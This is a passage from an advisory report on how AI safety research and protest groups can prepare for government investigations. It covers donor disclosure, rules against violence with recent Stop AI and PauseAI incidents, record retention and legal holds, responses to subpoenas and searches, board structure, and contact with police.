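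The argument for confidentiality is that donors can lose more from disclosure than the public gains. NSPM-7 directs investigators to look at funders as well as groups, and a published donor list gives them the names. An engineer at an AI company who gives $500 might reasonably fear for her job. Some donors would stop giving if their names were published, and an organization can't withdraw a published list if the political climate gets worse.

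These arguments mostly concern different donors, which makes a compromise possible. If six foundations give the group $2,160,000 and 1,200 individuals give the other $240,000, publishing six names would account for 90% of the money and expose none of the individuals. Private foundations in the United States already list their grants in public tax returns, so hiding their names would achieve little. The group could name every institution and anyone who gives more than $25,000, along with the amount, the country and any conditions. It would have to tell donors this in advance and turn down large gifts from people who insist on anonymity, which would sometimes hurt its finances.

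A group that discloses its donors is still just as dependent on them. If one foundation provides half of a $200,000 monthly budget and withdraws after a subpoena, the group loses $100,000 a month. A $600,000 reserve would cover that loss for six months while the group looks for other money.

### Rules against violence, and how groups have used them

A good conduct rule bans threats, praise for attacks on people or property, and the sharing of home addresses, even as a joke. It must also let members say that AI could kill everyone, since many joined because they believe it. PauseAI US tries to do both. In November 2025 it said its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Its organizers turn away protest signs with imagery such as blood and don't allow hyperbole that someone could take for a threat.

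At least two people should have the power to remove a member, so that one person's absence or friendship with the member can't delay the decision. Complaints about leaders should go to someone outside the group. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* names a role for receiving reports and lists responses that range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities. It also promises an outside contact for complaints about senior leaders, but that person is still "to be confirmed." PauseAI should fill the post soon, because the person who frightened other members at Stop AI was a founder.

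The response should depend on what the person has done. If a message is ambiguous, a moderator can ask the writer privately what it meant and record the answer. If someone praises or proposes violence, a moderator should remove them that day. If someone picks a target, looks for a weapon or scouts a building, whoever notices should call the police at once and then warn the people at risk, without waiting for the director's permission. A mistaken call can frighten an innocent person, so the caller should report the person's exact words and leave out guesses about their character.

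Stop AI faced such a decision in November 2025. By the group's account, its founder assaulted a member who had refused him access to its money, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI kept him from the money, expelled him and told the police. Members met him later on the day of the assault and did not think he was an immediate danger. When they found his home unlocked and empty on November 21, they warned the major AI companies and the public. WIRED reported that OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building.

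Stop AI handled the most important steps well. The founder had to ask someone else for the money, which also helped and is a good argument for requiring two people to approve payments. But the group ended its public warning with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack, and that criticism seems fair.

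The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had left warning signs in at least three places. In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to Goldman, he also asked on Stop AI's forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* describes an online exchange in which the accused man discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive.

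The message on PauseAI's server was ambiguous on its own. All three messages together would have alarmed most moderators, but apparently nobody saw all three. Groups could warn one another about people who post such messages, though a shared list of suspicious members would soon resemble the police files they object to. They could limit the warnings to people who have themselves raised the subject of violence, and delete each warning after a year if nothing more happens. Stop AI's firm answer was right, but a moderator could also have asked the man why he wanted to know.

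PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the group's contact with the suspect. Moderators had flagged one of his 34 messages as ambiguous and warned him. After the attack they banned him, and one moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, until colleagues realized investigators might need them. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, condemned the attack the same day and urged the authorities to prosecute.

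Critics of the movement thought the problem was what it says about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric." Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that there had been warning signs all along, including the scare at OpenAI in November. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called some criticism of AI "not necessarily responsible." His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics of AI together as "doomers," though he softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks.

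PauseAI responds that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to give people "something other than violence to do." The argument is plausible, but the suspect had found both groups' forums and allegedly attacked anyway. The critics can't show that he would have been harmless without those forums, and he could also have heard warnings of extinction from AI executives.

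The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. A group might therefore be tempted to condemn such outbursts only vaguely, so funders should insist on a clear condemnation.

Policy groups have this problem too. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, hired a podcast host to run its public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The center could have checked his public statements before hiring him.

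### What to keep, and when to stop deleting

DLA Piper (2025) advises nonprofits to keep financial records and donor communications complete and easy to find in an audit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy, however, quotes an adviser who calls emails "always the most dangerous things" and suggests considering routine deletion after six months or a year. Both recommendations are sound, because an auditor will ask for invoices and an investigator may find a careless joke in an old email.

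The schedule below borrows from three nonprofit models: Woodruff Place's *Document Policy* (2022), Green Planet Films' *Document Retention and Destruction Policy* and Blue Avocado's *Model Document Retention Policy for Nonprofits*. The periods for grants, misconduct reports, email and chat are suggestions for an AI safety group. A lawyer should check the whole schedule, since state law and government grants can require longer retention periods.

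| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Charter, board minutes, tax returns, audit reports | Permanently |
| Ledgers, invoices, payroll | 7 years |
| Grant agreements, spending reports, log of foreign contacts | 7 years after the grant or contact ends |
| Personnel files | 7 years after the person leaves |
| Job applications, volunteer records | 3 years |
| Reports of threats or misconduct | 3 years after the case closes |
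| Ordinary email | 1 year |
| Internal chat | 30 days |

Under PauseAI's protocol, misconduct records are kept only "as long as necessary," with no fixed period. The person in charge of the files then has to decide when to delete them, and any deletion may look selective. A retention schedule also can't control copies held by other people. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* notes that committee chairmen have demanded documents from prominent foundations, and a foundation may keep a group's applications and emails for decades.

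A legal hold overrides the schedule. Under the U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, destroying records to obstruct an investigation can be a federal crime even when someone does it only "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter. PauseAI's moderator seems not to have intended to obstruct anyone. But the missing messages would have looked terrible, and they were PauseAI's best evidence that the man had not called for violence.

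To start a legal hold, one named person writes to everyone who might have relevant records, including moderators and volunteers. That person describes the subject and dates in plain words, tells people to turn off disappearing messages, and asks each of them to confirm. The technical lead stops automatic deletion and copies anything that is about to expire. The hold ends when a lawyer decides so in writing. Discord offers the option to delete a person's posts when banning them, so moderators should learn to ban people without deleting their posts. PauseAI tells chapter leaders to delete their own notes after submitting a report, and that instruction needs an exception for holds.

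Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that is highly critical of the Trump administration. Its *What if … your organization is subject to politicized executive actions?* (2025) advises staff to keep destroying records on the normal schedule unless a lawyer tells them otherwise. Blue Avocado's model policy stops all destruction as soon as law enforcement is investigating. Blue Avocado's rule is safer for a small group that may not be able to reach a lawyer over a weekend. But it also preserves messages from confidential contacts, so the lawyer should narrow the range of records being kept within days.

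### Four kinds of demand

Staff who can't tell a request from an order may hand over too much, or refuse something they have to allow.

| Demand | Does the group have to comply? | Room to negotiate | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary interview | No | Complete | Take the agent's card and say that a lawyer will call |
| Congressional letter | No, but a subpoena may follow | Wide, including the deadline | Have a lawyer call the committee's staff |
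| Civil subpoena | Yes, unless the group objects properly or a judge narrows it | Considerable | Write down the deadline and start a legal hold |
| Search warrant | Yes, immediately | Almost none | Ask for a copy and watch the search |

Employees may decline an interview, but their employer can't forbid them to talk. Bloomberg Law warns that such an order could amount to obstruction of justice or witness tampering. The group should tell staff that the choice is theirs and that it will find them a lawyer either way.

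Most congressional letters don't lead to hearings, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's advisers. If the group answers, the committee may publish whatever it receives. Protect Democracy suggests that the group's lawyer also call the committee's minority staff, who may know which other groups received the same letter. Refusing a congressional subpoena is riskier, but a contempt finding generally requires votes in committee and on the floor, which leaves time to negotiate.

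Control of Congress partly determines which groups receive these letters. Inside Political Law, a legal blog, urges organizations to prepare for a wave of Democratic investigations. If Democrats won a majority, the Republican chairmen who investigated foreign funding would lose their subpoena power. But Democrats may want to investigate AI companies, and a friendly committee that subpoenas an evaluator's messages could expose the evaluator's contacts as badly as a hostile one.

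A group that accepts a subpoena at the door can still ask for more time, object to parts of it or ask a judge to block it. In a federal lawsuit, written objections are usually due within 14 days, or sooner if the subpoena sets an earlier deadline. Grand jury subpoenas are harder to resist, and courts rarely block them, according to Napa Legal Institute's *When the Government Comes Knocking*. Tax officials may begin with a compliance check instead of an audit. A nonprofit can decline the check without a penalty, but any concerns the officials find can lead to an audit, as ICNL's *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* explains.

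During a search, staff should never block an agent. One person should follow the agents, write down what they open and take, and object aloud if they go beyond the warrant. Protect Democracy adds that a lawyer can ask agents to seal anything that may be privileged, and that the group being searched is entitled to a receipt.

### The first 30 days

The plan should fit on one page. Everyone needs a paper copy at home, because agents may go there first or take the phone that holds the lawyer's number.

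| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Whoever answers the door | Asks for names, badges and any document; calls the response lead; answers no questions about the group's work and agrees to no search |
| First hour | Response lead or her deputy | Calls the lawyer and sends a photo of the document; assigns someone to watch any search |
| Same day | Director and technical lead | Start the legal hold; tell the staff and the board's chair; remind staff of their rights |
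| Days 2–3 | Lawyer | Talks to everyone the agents approached; checks whether anyone needs a separate lawyer; reads the insurance policy |
| Days 4–7 | Lawyer | Asks the sender for more time and a narrower demand |
| Days 8–14 | Board and lawyer | Decide what to fight; file any objections; tell the main funders |
| Days 15–30 | Lawyer and two staff members | Collect and review documents; hand over what the group has to; list what it is withholding |

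The group should tell any donor or company contact named in the requested records about the demand before handing anything over, so that they can get their own lawyer and perhaps object. The group's lawyer should approve each conversation, because some demands come with an order not to disclose them. One person should speak to the press, and everyone else should avoid writing about the demand, even on Signal.

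The group should rehearse the plan once a year with the director absent. An hour is enough to find gaps, such as nobody else knowing the lawyer's name. Funders can pay for the rehearsal and recommend lawyers in advance, but Arnold & Porter warns that funders should not direct a grantee's response to an actual investigation.

### Boards, insurance and separate organizations

A board of the founder's friends is unlikely to question the founder. At least one member should come from outside the movement, read the accounts and receive complaints about leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Strong Policies Shield Tax-Exempts From ‘Domestic Terror’ Probes* recommends updating rules on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and grants, and retraining staff on them. Policies that nobody follows may be worse than none, because an investigator can quote them against the group.

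Directors and officers insurance can pay some legal costs, but policies differ on whether a subpoena counts as a claim. The group should ask about this before it signs, and it should buy early, since insurers turned away the Midas Project after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

Many groups that do research and lobbying consider splitting in two because American charities may lobby only within limits. Under the formula that most charities can choose, the example group could spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, or $270,000 of its $2.4 million. A second organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code would not have this limit, but its donors could not deduct their gifts. For a group that spends $100,000 a year on lobbying, a second board and set of accounts would probably be a waste of money.

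The argument for separating protest is stronger, at least for groups that plan to break the law. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that an antiwar group could not be tax-exempt because it mainly organized protests at which it urged people to violate local ordinances. A research institute that planned to block an AI company's doors would risk its exemption as well as its reputation.

Separate organizations need their own money, decisions and records, or a court may treat them as one. Even organizations that are truly separate can be investigated or reported on together. NSPM-7 covers funders and employees, and the FBI once opened a case on every chapter of CISPES because of one informant's claims. After the attack on Altman's home, reporters covered PauseAI and Stop AI together, although PauseAI US had long since broken with Stop AI's founders over tactics.

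Making local chapters independent can also limit claims of foreign influence. PauseAI is a Dutch foundation, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), so if it directed an American chapter's lobbying, that chapter might have to register under FARA. PauseAI US is a separate organization, which makes this less likely. But a central office can't easily discipline a chapter it doesn't control. It could license its name to chapters on the condition that they follow its conduct rules, and withdraw the license if they don't.

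### Whether to talk to the police

Protest groups disagree about contact with the police. PauseAI US consults the authorities and a site's security staff when planning its demonstrations, and PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* asks people to report threatening behavior to organizers or the police. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Rebel Agreement* states, "We don't talk to the police unless trained to do so."

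Contact can prevent misunderstandings. An officer who knows a group's organizer can call her about an alarming rumor, and she knows whom to call if a member becomes dangerous or someone threatens the group. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) argues that officials should engage with groups that want AI regulation, because treating such groups as extremists could strengthen the real extremists.

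An officer may also be collecting intelligence. A friendly question about who is coming on Saturday can produce a list of names, and the next question may be about another group. Volunteers who are not citizens may stay away if they think the organizers report on them.

A group can keep most of the benefits of talking to the police by limiting what it discusses. One or two trained people should talk to them about the time and place of protests and about specific threats, and keep notes of what they said. They should not discuss members' opinions, other groups or who attended a meeting. PauseAI tells protesters in its code to cooperate with officers but doesn't say whether they should answer questions about one another, and adding a sentence on that would help. If officers use these conversations to build files on peaceful members, the group should stop talking to them except to report danger.

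Evaluators can't keep the same distance from governments, because governments may be their clients. They can still write down what each agency may ask for, and refuse to pass on gossip about companies' employees or other AI safety groups.

### What each kind of group should do first

A three-person institute should spend an afternoon with a lawyer drafting a one-page response plan and a short retention schedule. It can then put its grants into written agreements. Next, it should appoint an outside board member who reads the accounts. It doesn't need a second legal entity, and a long manual would take time away from research.

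A model evaluator should begin with its contracts, each of which should state who must be told, and how quickly, if a government demands a company's information. The evaluator should then publish its funders and any financial ties to the companies it tests. It also needs to keep test logs longer than chat messages, since a company may dispute a finding a year later and nobody could check the finding without the logs.

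A protest network should start with its conduct rule and the moderators who enforce it, because a stranger on its server can do more harm than a subpoena, and do it faster. The moderators need to practice calling the police about a real threat and banning someone without deleting their messages, since both are easy to get wrong under pressure. After that, the network should require two people to approve payments and give every volunteer a card explaining what to do if an agent comes to the door.
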